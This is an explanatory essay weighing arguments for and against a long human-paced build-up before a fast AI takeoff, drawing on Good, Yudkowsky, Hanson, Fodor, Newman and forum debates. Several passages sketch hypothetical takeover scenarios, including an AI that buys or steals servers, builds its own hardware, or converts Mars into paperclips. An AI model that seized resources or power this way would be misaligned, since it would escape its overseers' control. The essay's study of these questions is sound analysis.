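# The Slow Prologue Before a Fast AI Takeoff: Arguments For and Against

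## What recursive self-improvement is, and what the slow prologue claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) does work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. Some writers on the future of AI expect this process, once well under way, to take machines far past human ability within days or months. Some of them also expect a long wait first, the slow prologue, while human researchers, working at human speed, build and train the system that will eventually take over the work. Others think the prologue could be short, could pass unnoticed, or was nearly over by late 2026.

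### Good's argument and the terms that grew from it

The thought that machines might pull away quickly once they had begun to think is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the thought its standard form in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes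 the paragraph and notes that plenty of people have since questioned it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of a sudden explosion.)

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It includes no estimate of how long people will need to build that machine or how long each later round of design will take. According to the abstract of the 1965 paper, people will need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought to design the first ultraintelligent machine, and machines will design all later ones. Good also thought it more probable than not that the first would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*), but it did not.

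The idea became more specific in the 1990s. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. According to *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place, such a program would probably start with very little intelligence and reach human level and beyond by rewriting itself many times. This is hard to reconcile with a slow prologue, because if a weak program can make most of the improvements by itself, people only need to build the first version.

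AI companies now use the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." In this sense, the system improves the next model, which has to be trained, rather than editing its own source code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, and the "strong" kind, in which it gets better at improving. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong kind. Eric Drexler, whose view *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises, doubts that there is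 a line to draw, because technology already helps make technology and there is a continuum from a whole world working on one system to one system working only on itself. In this broad sense, some recursion has been going on for as long as programmers have used software to write software, and the dispute is about when it becomes strong enough to matter.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard (or fast) takeoff lasts minutes to months, too little time for institutions to respond. A soft (or slow) takeoff lasts years or decades. In the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky sketches, the first AI to make sustained gains by improving itself rewrites its software and buys or steals more servers, without having to wait for a new chip factory. By the time the easy gains run out, the AI can design molecular machinery, which it uses to build faster processors.

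### The claim in four premises

The slow-prologue view, set out as an argument, has four premises:

1. An AI system must be competent at AI research before it can improve itself much.
2. Systems less competent than that speed the research little.
3. Reaching that competence takes a long period of human-paced building and training.
4. Once a system has that competence, the loop runs fast.

Premises 1 to 3 account for the long prologue, and premise 4 accounts for the fast takeoff. Each premise needs its own defence, because a person can accept almost any of them without accepting the others.

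The idea that a machine needs a certain competence before it can usefully build machines has a precedent in John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on how an automaton could reproduce itself. As Zhang and colleagues recount, von Neumann concluded that an automaton below a critical size of "complication" can make only automata simpler than itself, while one above it can make others as complex or more so, and the process can become explosive. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that language models have a similar threshold, which they tie to a model's capacity to simulate and assess its own workings. They offer this as an analogy, and it is only that, because competence at AI research differs from the ability to copy oneself and may well come in degrees.

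Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but the argument depends heavily on it. Someone may grant that a mediocre system cannot improve itself alone and still think that it makes human researchers twice as productive. In that case the build-up is no longer human-paced, which casts doubt on premise 3 as well. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' effective labour. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example in which uplift is tiny. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop exists, but it is too weak for anyone to notice. Defenders of premise 2 have to hold that the uplift from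 AI systems stays nearly this small until they are competent researchers.

There is no agreement on how long the "long" period in premise 3 is or when it starts, and "human-paced" is also vague. Anthropic divides its own history into four stages: people wrote the code themselves, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then used agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. A last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, has no date. A defender of the prologue has to say at which of these stages AI development stopped, or will stop, moving at human speed.

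The fast loop of premise 4 does not follow from the other premises. J. Storrs Hall points out in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) that even if human beings can build an intellect equal to their own, and it can build another equal, unlimited improvement does not follow. The argument also needs something like the "proportionality thesis" of the philosopher David Chalmers, which Yudkowsky quotes. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Yudkowsky also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which this thesis fails. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*), reinvests it to get log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. The sequence soon settles at a limit, and a prologue of any length could end the same way.

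### How long the prologue lasts and how fast the takeoff goes

The length of the human-paced period is separate from the speed of the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, so a long human-paced period does not imply a slow transition.

The first nuclear reactor shows why the slide is a mistake. In 1942, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite bricks layer by layer. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. A burst of neutrons dies away if *k* is below one and multiplies if *k* is above one. As Yudkowsky tells it, Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57, and the team held it back with neutron-absorbing rods. As they pulled a rod out in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time, until Fermi ordered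 it pulled out a final twelve inches. The level then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

At that point *k* was 1.0006. The doubling was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times as fast. This difference depends on how long each round of the reaction takes, which can't be inferred from the number of layers in the stack. Yudkowsky rightly declines to argue from uranium to AI, but the example shows that a slow assembly can precede either a slow rise or a violent one.

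All four combinations of prologue and takeoff have turned up in the debate, if one counts the prologue from the time of writing:

- *Long prologue, fast takeoff.* A commenter under the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* imagines that superintelligence needs 10^34 computing operations to train and that the first AI able to transform the world needs 3 × 10^33. Both may be a long way off. Yet the second figure is nearly a third of the first, so the two systems could arrive a year apart.
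- *Short prologue, fast takeoff.* *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, puts a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another in 2027.
- *Long prologue, slow takeoff.* Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) forecasts a transformation later this century, in which many sectors of society adjust together to small advances.
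- *Short prologue, slow takeoff.* In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a reposted statement by OpenAI, many at the company call this the safest of the four. They reason that an early start leaves less of a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computing power far beyond what a newly found design needs, which would let people copy it or speed it up at once.

The OpenAI passage expresses a preference, and the others are forecasts or illustrations. Most such texts also use the term "timeline", which means the calendar time from now until AI reaches some level. A timeline shrinks as the years pass, but the prologue includes the years already spent. The same commenter points out that someone who predicted in 2000 that a quick takeoff would happen before 2029 would have had a long timeline, while someone who predicts this today has a short one. So a person can consistently believe that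 the prologue is long and that it is almost over.

### What people mean by "slow takeoff"

Much of the confusion about takeoff speed comes from writers measuring it from different starting points. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 6* classes a takeoff of minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. A system might reach human level, need another twenty years of human work before crossover (Bostrom's term for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work), and then become superintelligent in a week. By Bostrom's definition that takeoff is slow, but a defender of the slow prologue would call the same events a hard takeoff with a long build-up.

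Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from an even earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of the report, gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. This definition counts much of the build-up as part of the takeoff. Paul Christiano measures takeoff by the growth of the whole economy, and calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

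Other writers use "slow" to describe the shape of the curve, with little regard to duration. The LessWrong post against the term "slow takeoff" objects that people use it to mean smooth progress, which may well reach the end sooner because AI helps to build AI all the way along. The economist Robin Hanson opposed Yudkowsky's hard takeoff for years, and readers have often classed Hanson as "slow". But as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains, Hanson's objection was to the idea that one project would outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson thought the world economy might come to double in a matter of months.

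### Why it matters

The speed of takeoff matters because it affects how much time people have to notice what is happening, prepare for it and correct mistakes. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favours a gradual transition because it lets people and institutions see the systems at work, adapt the economy and pass regulation. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes a similar case in its textbook. If takeoff is slow and a safety method turns out to be faulty, developers can fix it before AI becomes much more powerful. A long prologue also gives people years to prepare, but those years are less useful. If premise 2 is right, the systems available then do little to speed research, and their faults may be a poor guide to the faults of systems that do. Someone can also accept a slow prologue and still expect a fast takeoff. OpenAI allows that the transition may start slowly, but expects it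 to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Any corrections that depend on watching the self-improvement loop run would then have to be made during those stages. Fermi could stop the pile because the team had worked out beforehand how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody yet understood the algorithms of thought comparably well.

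## The case that building and training must come first

The most literal argument for a slow prologue likens building a thinking machine to raising a person. A reader made it in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post by multifoliaterose (2010). The reader doubted a hard takeoff because a machine would have to keep doubling its hardware, as rewriting its own software would not be enough. Chips improve slowly because it is hard to build machinery to very fine tolerances, and clever ideas do little to speed that up. Even with more hardware, the machine would be no smarter until it had taken the time to read a great deal more and prove many more theorems for itself.

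### A machine that has to grow up

Another participant asked whether hardware or software was the main thing holding AI back. If it was hardware, AI might be fairly near, since chips were improving fast. If it was software, people would find the right program long after computers had become powerful enough to run it. Early AIs could then run very fast or in many copies, or their makers could trim the program until it needed far less hardware. The participant thought it hard to defend the view that AI is a long way off and yet will have no hardware to spare when it comes.

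The reader answered with an analogy to brain development. People would first have to design hardware modules comparable to neurons, probably several dozen kinds, and arrange them so that each could form physical connections with others nearby. They would then need a program that, like embryonic development, laid down a few starting connections. Training like a human being's, from the first neural activity in the womb to graduate school, would then add many more. The reader guessed that the program would be a few million lines of code and that people would need at least a few decades to find and write it. By the reader's estimate, evolution took 500 million years to do so, starting from the neuron.

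In this account, the search for the program takes decades. Training adds perhaps twenty-five years if it runs at human speed, and much less if it runs faster. But the search is a software delay, and chips keep improving while it goes on. That improvement would fail to provide the needed hardware only if the neuron-like modules were too unusual for ordinary progress in chips to supply. That was a reasonable guess in 2010, but it has turned out wrong for the neural networks behind today's AI systems. Their connections are numbers in a computer's memory, and they run on chips that companies order by the hundred thousand.

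The reader in the 2010 thread wanted to defend a long build-up followed by a gentle takeoff, and the reply about hardware counts against only the gentle takeoff. *Why early singularities are softer* (Anders Sandberg, 2010) describes a conversation in which Sandberg and Carl Shulman argued that an early takeoff would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. They were answering people who infer from Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do for its price, that cheap processors as powerful as a brain will arrive by about 2040 and that human-level AI will follow within thirty years. But if prices kept halving every eighteen months for those thirty years, the same money would buy about a million times as much computing power at the end as at the start. An AI that arrived at the end would have an enormous hardware overhang to expand into, while one that arrived at the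 start would have almost none. So if the prologue is long because the software is missing, its length makes a fast takeoff more likely.

Two days later the reader conceded that a small change of settings might improve a system as much as repeated doublings of hardware were supposed to. For example, cutting the maximum number of inputs to each artificial neuron from eight to seven might stop some wasteful process and improve performance by several orders of magnitude. The reader now put the chance that the first takeoff would be hard at about 10%, and the chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen would be hard at about 30%. These are guesses, but they come from the person who had argued for slow growth, and they are consistent with a system spending decades in development and still improving suddenly at the end.

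Elsewhere under multifoliaterose's post, a commenter made a version of the argument that does not depend on brains. The commenter argued that even with an excellent theory of general intelligence, the engineering might take several decades, for instance because the standard design of computers is unsuited to general intelligence. But the commenter could not see how it would take a century or two, given that a century earlier people had barely managed powered flight. This version is harder to refute because it doesn't specify what engineering is missing, but that also makes it impossible to tell from the argument how much work is left.

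### How far a machine can compress experience

If a machine needed twenty-five years of schooling at human pace, the prologue would be long however much chips improved. The usual reply is that machines can go through the same experience much faster. In a forum debate about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, one commenter estimated how much experience a human professional accumulates. A thirty-year-old professional has spent perhaps 40,000 hours on Go, at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for twenty years. A game has about 200 moves and takes about an hour to play, but a student can read through a published game in five minutes. The commenter concluded that a top professional has absorbed between 100,000 and a million games, or 20 to 200 million positions. AlphaGo learned at first from 29 million positions in 160,000 recorded games, most of them between amateurs.

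The commenter's upper figure is too high. At five minutes a game, 40,000 hours is enough for 480,000 games, while a professional who only played and never read would get through 40,000 games. That gives a range of 8 to 96 million positions. AlphaGo's 29 million is still within it, so the comparison holds. But AlphaGo was faster. The commenter estimated that the brain works at about 100 steps a second, and that AlphaGo's networks ran ten times as fast on a single machine and perhaps a hundred times as fast across hundreds of machines. At a hundred times the speed, 40,000 hours shrink to 400, or about seventeen days.

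A more serious problem with the comparison, as another participant pointed out, is that part of AlphaGo's strength came from later training on millions of games it had played against itself. A million games at an hour each would fill twenty-five professional careers. Anyone who cites AlphaGo to show that machines now learn as efficiently as people is therefore leaving out most of its experience. But AlphaGo is stronger evidence than the commenter suggested that a machine can fit a lifetime's practice into weeks.

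Self-play worked in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won, so every game gives it a clear result to learn from. Critics in the same debate objected that real life has far more possible combinations and seldom has a clear winner. One added that a general intelligence would also have to revisit problems it had already solved to look for better solutions, so its work would grow roughly with the square of its experience (twice the experience would mean four times the work). No one in the exchange gave evidence for this rate of growth, but the objection that real life lacks Go's perfect simulation and clear results is sound, and it limits what we can infer from AlphaGo.

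A budget calculation from another forum thread leads to a similar conclusion. The calculation assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months and that a project has a fixed sum to spend on one computer. A computer bought fifty years before the project's deadline would be obsolete for most of its life, while one bought five minutes before would have only five minutes to run. To get the most computation done by the deadline, the developers should buy it about two years ahead (eighteen months divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is 2.16 years). So if hardware is what holds AI back, the first system to succeed will have spent about two years in training. If it needed twenty years' worth of human experience, it must have been running at ten times human speed, and it can keep running at that speed afterwards. If its developers tried a hundred such variants in turn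 on the same machine during those two years, it must have been running at a thousand times human speed.

The calculation assumes that a machine, like a person, needs about as much computation for an hour of learning as for an hour of acting. Modern training does not work that way, and companies do not keep to fixed budgets either. The other party to the exchange objected that a three-year-old has not had twenty years of experience, and that even a twenty-year-old has spent much of that time asleep or watching television. If so, the early machine need not be very fast, since gaining three years of experience in two years of training takes only one and a half times human speed. That supports the case for a slower takeoff but not the case for a long training period, because training takes about two years on either set of numbers.

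Human childhood is also a poor guide because every child has to go through it separately, so a second graduate takes another twenty years. A machine has to learn something only once, and its owners can then copy the result to another computer.

### One human-level AI among thousands of specialists

A defender of the prologue can grant all this and make a different argument, about competence. Suppose training has produced a system as able as one person. No one person could have built that system, which took many specialists many years, so there is little reason to expect one more mind of ordinary ability to take over the work.

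A LessWrong commenter turned this into two stories. In "Foom", a hacker in a parent's basement writes a self-improving program, and ten minutes later it has conquered the world and converted Mars into paperclips. In "Moof", Google finishes training the first human-level AI after five years of hard work. It is about as intelligent as a five-year-old, and in its first public sentence it asks to watch a cartoon. A few years later anyone can summon a human-level assistant on a phone, and nobody is greatly shocked because phones have had weaker assistants since the mid-2010s. In support of the second story, the commenter argues that an AI would have to outdo some two hundred years of human effort on thinking machines. By the time it arrived, people would have found most of the easy improvements, and the rest would take more than human intelligence to find, so the first human-level AI would be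 no better at improving itself than the first human was.

The comparison with the first human is weak, as a reply in the thread showed. The first humans had no idea that logic gates were possible, and hardly any of their descendants were looking for them. An AI would be more like a child with an internet connection. It could read about mathematics and computer science, then the latest papers on AI, then its own source code. The claim about easy improvements also depends on a coincidence, that people would run out of improvements they could find just as machines reached human level. This did not happen in chess, where programmers of ordinary ability could still improve programs that already played as well as people.

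The reply continued the Moof story. Six months after the childlike AI appears, Google has raised it to an IQ of 103, and it does simple programming jobs. Two weeks later a few adjustments bring it to 140, it goes from 500 to 1,000 times human speed by making better use of its processors, and it produces several publishable results in AI research a day. Two weeks after that, it is building its own hardware with self-replicating machines. All this takes about seven months. But the AI already ran at 500 times human speed before it had done anything to improve itself, and the commenter who wrote the Moof story objected to this. The commenter had imagined a system that thinks at human speed on a machine costing more than ten million dollars and gets faster only as chips do, and held that if the first human-level AI runs 500 times faster than a person, the Foom has already happened. I think that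 is right, and it means the two disagreed less about self-improvement than about how much computing power would be available when the first human-level AI arrived.

Neither story describes what followed very well. The systems that came into wide use in the 2020s could write working code and pass examinations but failed at things a small child finds easy. The best AI never resembled a five-year-old, and there was no reason to think its abilities would arrive in the same order as a child's. This matters for the prologue because skill at AI research might come well before many ordinary human skills, so "human level" may be the wrong threshold to wait for.

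Copying is the more general answer to the argument from competence, and Steve Newman, a software engineer, roughly estimates its effect in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He guesses that 10,000 people will have contributed to the first AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. One such AI would add only 0.01% to that workforce, as the argument from competence suggests, but the company that owns it can run many copies. To estimate how many, Newman doubles ChatGPT's reported 100 million users and assumes each spends a minute a day on it, which gives about 140,000 simultaneous conversations. If a human-level system needs about the same share of the chips then available, the company could run 140,000 AI researchers at once. Because they would work around the clock, about four times a person's hours, and waste less time, Newman counts them as a million people, or a hundred times the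 original workforce.

Newman admits that the figures are very rough, but they do show that the argument from competence holds only for a single system, and no company would run only one. Copying cannot make up for missing ability, however. If a system cannot design an experiment, a hundred thousand copies of it will not design one together. The argument therefore supports premise 1, the need for competence at AI research, but not the idea that a long struggle would follow once a system had it.

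Newman thinks even a million extra researchers might not start an explosion. Computing power for test runs would not grow a hundredfold with them, so many of their ideas would go untested. Newman cites one estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them with cheap AIs would free little money. The pace of progress might double for a while, or the extra labour might only maintain it as improvements became harder to find. Newman concludes that a takeoff needs AIs "at least modestly superhuman at the critical tasks of AI research", because better researchers, unlike more researchers of the same quality, would get more out of each experiment. That requirement is higher than human level, so it lengthens the prologue.

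Newman's own arithmetic counts against premise 2, however. When AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, the people it frees can move to the other half, which is loosely like doubling the staff. At 90%, it is like having ten times the staff. Both figures are one divided by the share of tasks left to people, and they assume that people move between tasks without loss. Most of the gain comes late, which favors defenders of the prologue. But a doubling at the halfway mark is already far more than the 0.05% saving in the search-engine example, and "human-paced" would be a strange description of the second half of the climb.

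Newman wrote in the days of GPT-4 and early coding assistants, when the uplift looked negligible. Newman reasoned that if junior-level coding had been holding up progress, the companies would have hired more junior programmers. Newman also quotes a contrary observation by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who knew of someone in machine learning who put off coding tasks when ChatGPT went down for six hours. The reasoning about junior programmers was good at the time, but it applies only to an assistant that does junior work. It was much weaker by June 2026, when Anthropic's agents were delegating hours of work to one another.

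### Thousands of small insights

The basement hacker of the Foom story needs a single brilliant idea. Hanson argued against that possibility in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

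Hanson considers Douglas Engelbart's team the nearest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before the rest of the world had them. The team used its own tools, as the plan required. Yet Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and it never became radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubts that a look at modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users.

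Yudkowsky answered by asking what set Engelbart apart from the cases in which a newcomer did take over the world, as human brains had done. His explanation was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. Hanson was not sure what this meant, and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools. Yudkowsky has a point, because a better training method changes the system that will look for the next one, whereas the mouse changed what Engelbart's programmers could do without changing the programmers themselves. But this difference affects how fast the loop runs once a system can find such methods, and doesn't make the first thousand small insights any easier to find. Engelbart's team, which ran out of money, is also weak evidence for a general rule about tools because it is a single case.

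James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, makes a similar objection to Bostrom. Bostrom had suggested that if one missing insight delayed human-level AI, the final breakthrough might take AI directly from below human level to far above it. Fodor finds it "grossly implausible" that one insight would be enough, because human intelligence involves so many different abilities and the field has advanced slowly and steadily for sixty years. A commenter replied that the progress had looked rather jumpy, but also quoted Christiano, whose view is closer to Fodor's. Christiano argues that when something important did depend on a key insight, people had almost always found it long before they needed it, or had found a weak version and improved it over many years. His best counterexample is nuclear weapons, where there is a physical gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

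Some people reject the idea that the brain is a collection of many separate tricks. They hold a view they know is unpopular, that nearly the whole cortex runs a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. If they are right, one discovery might matter enormously, and thousands of separate insights would not be needed. The resulting system would still start with everything to learn, so it would still need a training period.

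Fodor also argues that any superintelligence will need many specialised subsystems, and that getting them to work together without bottlenecks will take a lot of trial and error. Until machines match people, the work will also be done with human levels of ability, and science has never moved from clearly below human level to far above it in days. This second point is Fodor's best argument for a prologue, though it covers only the period before parity and assumes that weaker AIs help little. The argument about subsystems is less secure. Bostrom had proposed that one lagging subsystem could hold back a whole AI until it passed some threshold, when the AI's ability would suddenly jump. Fodor calls this circular because it assumes that the lagging part can improve within days. But even if that part improves at an ordinary human pace, the whole system can go from useless to useful within days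 when the part crosses the threshold, provided everything else is ready.

Hanson's small insights include a great deal of knowledge about the world, and for this kind of insight the case for a long accumulation has weakened. Bostrom raised the possibility of a "content overhang", in which a capable AI starts with little data and then reads very quickly. Fodor replies that the time one AI takes to absorb data matters much less than the time between one version and the next, more capable one, because nobody knows how to build such an AI. Fodor is right about design, but concedes that absorbing knowledge people have already written down is not what takes the time. Language models take in a large share of the written record, which people had accumulated over centuries, within a single training run.

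### Learning that has to wait for the world

Much of what experts know is not written down. Newman quotes an essay by a journalist and an AI researcher who keep finding questions with no good answer on the internet or in books, because the experts who know the answer never recorded it. A master chef or a basketball star may be unable to put their skill into words at all. Another commenter on Fodor's critique argues that the content overhang may be much less useful to an agent than data from its own interactions with the world, because only the interaction data includes the results of its actions.

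Training on existing text also has a limit, since, as Newman observes, human writing is unlikely to take a model much past human ability. Repetition doesn't remove this limit, because a language model soon stops improving when it trains repeatedly on the same text. To improve further, the model needs new experience, and how long that takes to gather depends on its source. A computer can immediately check a proof, a program or a game of Go, so in those subjects a model can generate its own exercises and learn from the results, much as AlphaGo did. Newman, prompted by the researcher Jeremy Howard, concedes that models were already producing some of the training data for other models, and that this might advance the frontier.

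Other skills can be learned only as fast as real-world processes run. Fodor argues that new technology needs prototypes and experiments on mechanical, biological, chemical or social systems, that most of these systems are far too complicated to simulate, and that faster thinking does not make the experiments finish sooner. A thousand robots that share what they learn can gather a thousand days' experience in one day, but they still have to wait six months to find out how a patient is doing after six months. For skills limited in this way, the comparison with a human apprenticeship holds up fairly well, and so does the expectation of a long training period.

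Fodor uses the point mainly to show that a superintelligence could not seize power overnight, because it would need factories, power supplies and lawyers to obtain permits. Those delays come after the AI exists, so they don't show how long people must work to produce it. The length of the prologue depends on the kind of feedback that AI research itself needs, and most of that comes from computers. A researcher changes the training method, runs it and measures the result. The run may take weeks, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies the training of new models as the time lag in the software loop, but nobody has to wait for a child to grow or a patient to recover. Some research skills are harder to practise this way. It may take two years to find out whether a two-year research programme was a good idea, and the record of past programmes, which a model can read,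 includes too few of the ones that failed.

Making better chips requires building a factory first, and the feedback loop that runs through chip production has the longest delays of those Forethought describes.

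## The case for a short prologue and a sudden takeoff

The arguments for a long build-up rely heavily on how slowly people have improved AI and other technology so far. Yudkowsky has held since the 1990s that this record stops being a guide once an AI does the improving.

### Snaps and bottlenecks

In September 1998, Hanson asked Yudkowsky on a mailing list what could support a forecast of very fast growth in machine intelligence, other than comparisons with how other kinds of intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky answered that such comparisons mislead because nothing in nature redesigns itself. He expected a seed AI to develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people stepped in or added computing power. He reasoned that if a gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to find the next one, further gains follow quickly, and otherwise the AI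 stops improving. He guessed that the first bottleneck would come after the AI had optimised its own code and before it reached human intelligence.

Hanson raised three objections based on how human abilities have grown. People make the big, easy improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later. The whole economy improves together, whereas a seed AI would have to improve alone. Big, easy improvements are also very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted this for the last 50,000 years of human genetic evolution. He thought that on longer timescales evolution made no progress for long periods and then advanced suddenly, as it did with the Cro-Magnons. He saw the same pattern in AI research, which had produced a few big successes, such as neural networks, and a great many failures. He made an exception for fields such as voice recognition, where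 researchers had the right principles but progressed slowly because they lacked computing power.

Those exceptions describe the 2010s and 2020s better than the rule does. Neural networks were on Yudkowsky's list in 1998, and much of their later progress came from running improved versions on far more computing power. But people were still making the improvements, so that progress counts against his reading of AI's history more than against his claim about a machine that improves itself.

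In the same message, Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, predicted a slow prologue. He wrote that he fully expected "a long period while we add more computers" and keep adjusting the code.

### When the product is a better optimiser

In the 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published, Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies without changing how it worked, but a few of its products, such as cells and sex, did change it and opened new eras in the history of life. Similarly, people have invented writing and science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. The brain has worked at a nearly constant rate, and progress has sped up only because each invention makes others possible. An AI that could redesign itself down to its code would also change the process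 that makes the improvements. A graph of past growth would then be a misleading guide to the future, because it shows what a nearly constant process can do.

Yudkowsky did not apply this to every boost in intelligence. He found it plausible that if drugs began to add five IQ points each, the world economy would come to double every seven years, because the brain's basic design would stay the same. He also held the strongest form of premise 2 of the slow-prologue argument, that a weak AI "does nothing" because it can no more improve itself than a chimpanzee can rewrite its own brain.

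*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a bond to show how growth changes when output is reinvested. If an investor spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with it, growth is exponential, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Human brains of fixed ability already produce roughly exponential progress. If their output also improved the brains, Yudkowsky argues, progress should either die out, as improvements stop leading to further ones, or explode. A gentle rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow target he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

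One reader replied that *m* can take any value, so there is no line between fast and slow. Another, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he had declined to make numerical predictions. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers who don't know exactly where an asteroid will go can still estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit Earth.

A rough calculation shows what this answer assumes. Suppose the doubling time of an AI's ability could be anywhere from a microsecond to a billion years, with every factor of ten equally likely. That range covers about 22.5 factors of ten. Doubling times that people could follow, from one month to thirty years, cover about 2.6 of them, so a takeoff at that pace would have a probability of about 11%. But the starting point of the loop is not random, because, as Phil pointed out, people do all the early work on the AI, possibly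 for many years, and the AI depends on the human economy for parts even after that. The loop therefore begins at a human pace, and a defender of sudden takeoff has to explain what would make it speed up quickly.

### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns to intelligence need not diminish is human evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure, our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and later gains did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet humans have achieved far more. He infers that a few final changes to a design might turn a passable thinker into an extremely powerful one.

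He says the evidence only "lightly suggests" this, since a few million years leave time for many adaptations. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) guesses at a chain of them, in which modelling other individuals led to modelling oneself, then to language, and then to politics, which favoured those who could outwit the rest. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the point more cautiously in *New report*, a summary of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He takes the growth in brain size as evidence that additional brain became more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved.

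Hanson tested the theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but in his data the three transitions look similar in size. He also doubted that writing caused farming. Few people could write, and farming more plausibly began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He concluded that an AI might be fully able to change its own design and still lack the wisdom to change it usefully, which supports premise 1.

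Yudkowsky also replied that chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements in human brains, because genes seldom cross between species, whereas people copy one another's inventions. This helps explain why humans got so far ahead of their relatives but not why they improved so quickly, so it bears more on whether one AI would outstrip the others than on how suddenly AI would improve. He added that people could not install a better cortical algorithm in their own heads even if the AIs shared it freely.

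A later objection does address the speed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities jumped for reasons peculiar to evolution ("sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in what AI can do). In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, but human culture passes some of it on. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another version of the essay, shows how much learning was being lost. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes more than a billion in twenty years, while natural selection takes one step per generation. AI developers already keep what a model learns and train the next one on human writing, so they can't get a similar gain by starting to pass on learning. This is a better reply than Hanson's, though it leaves open whether a new method of learning could cause another jump.

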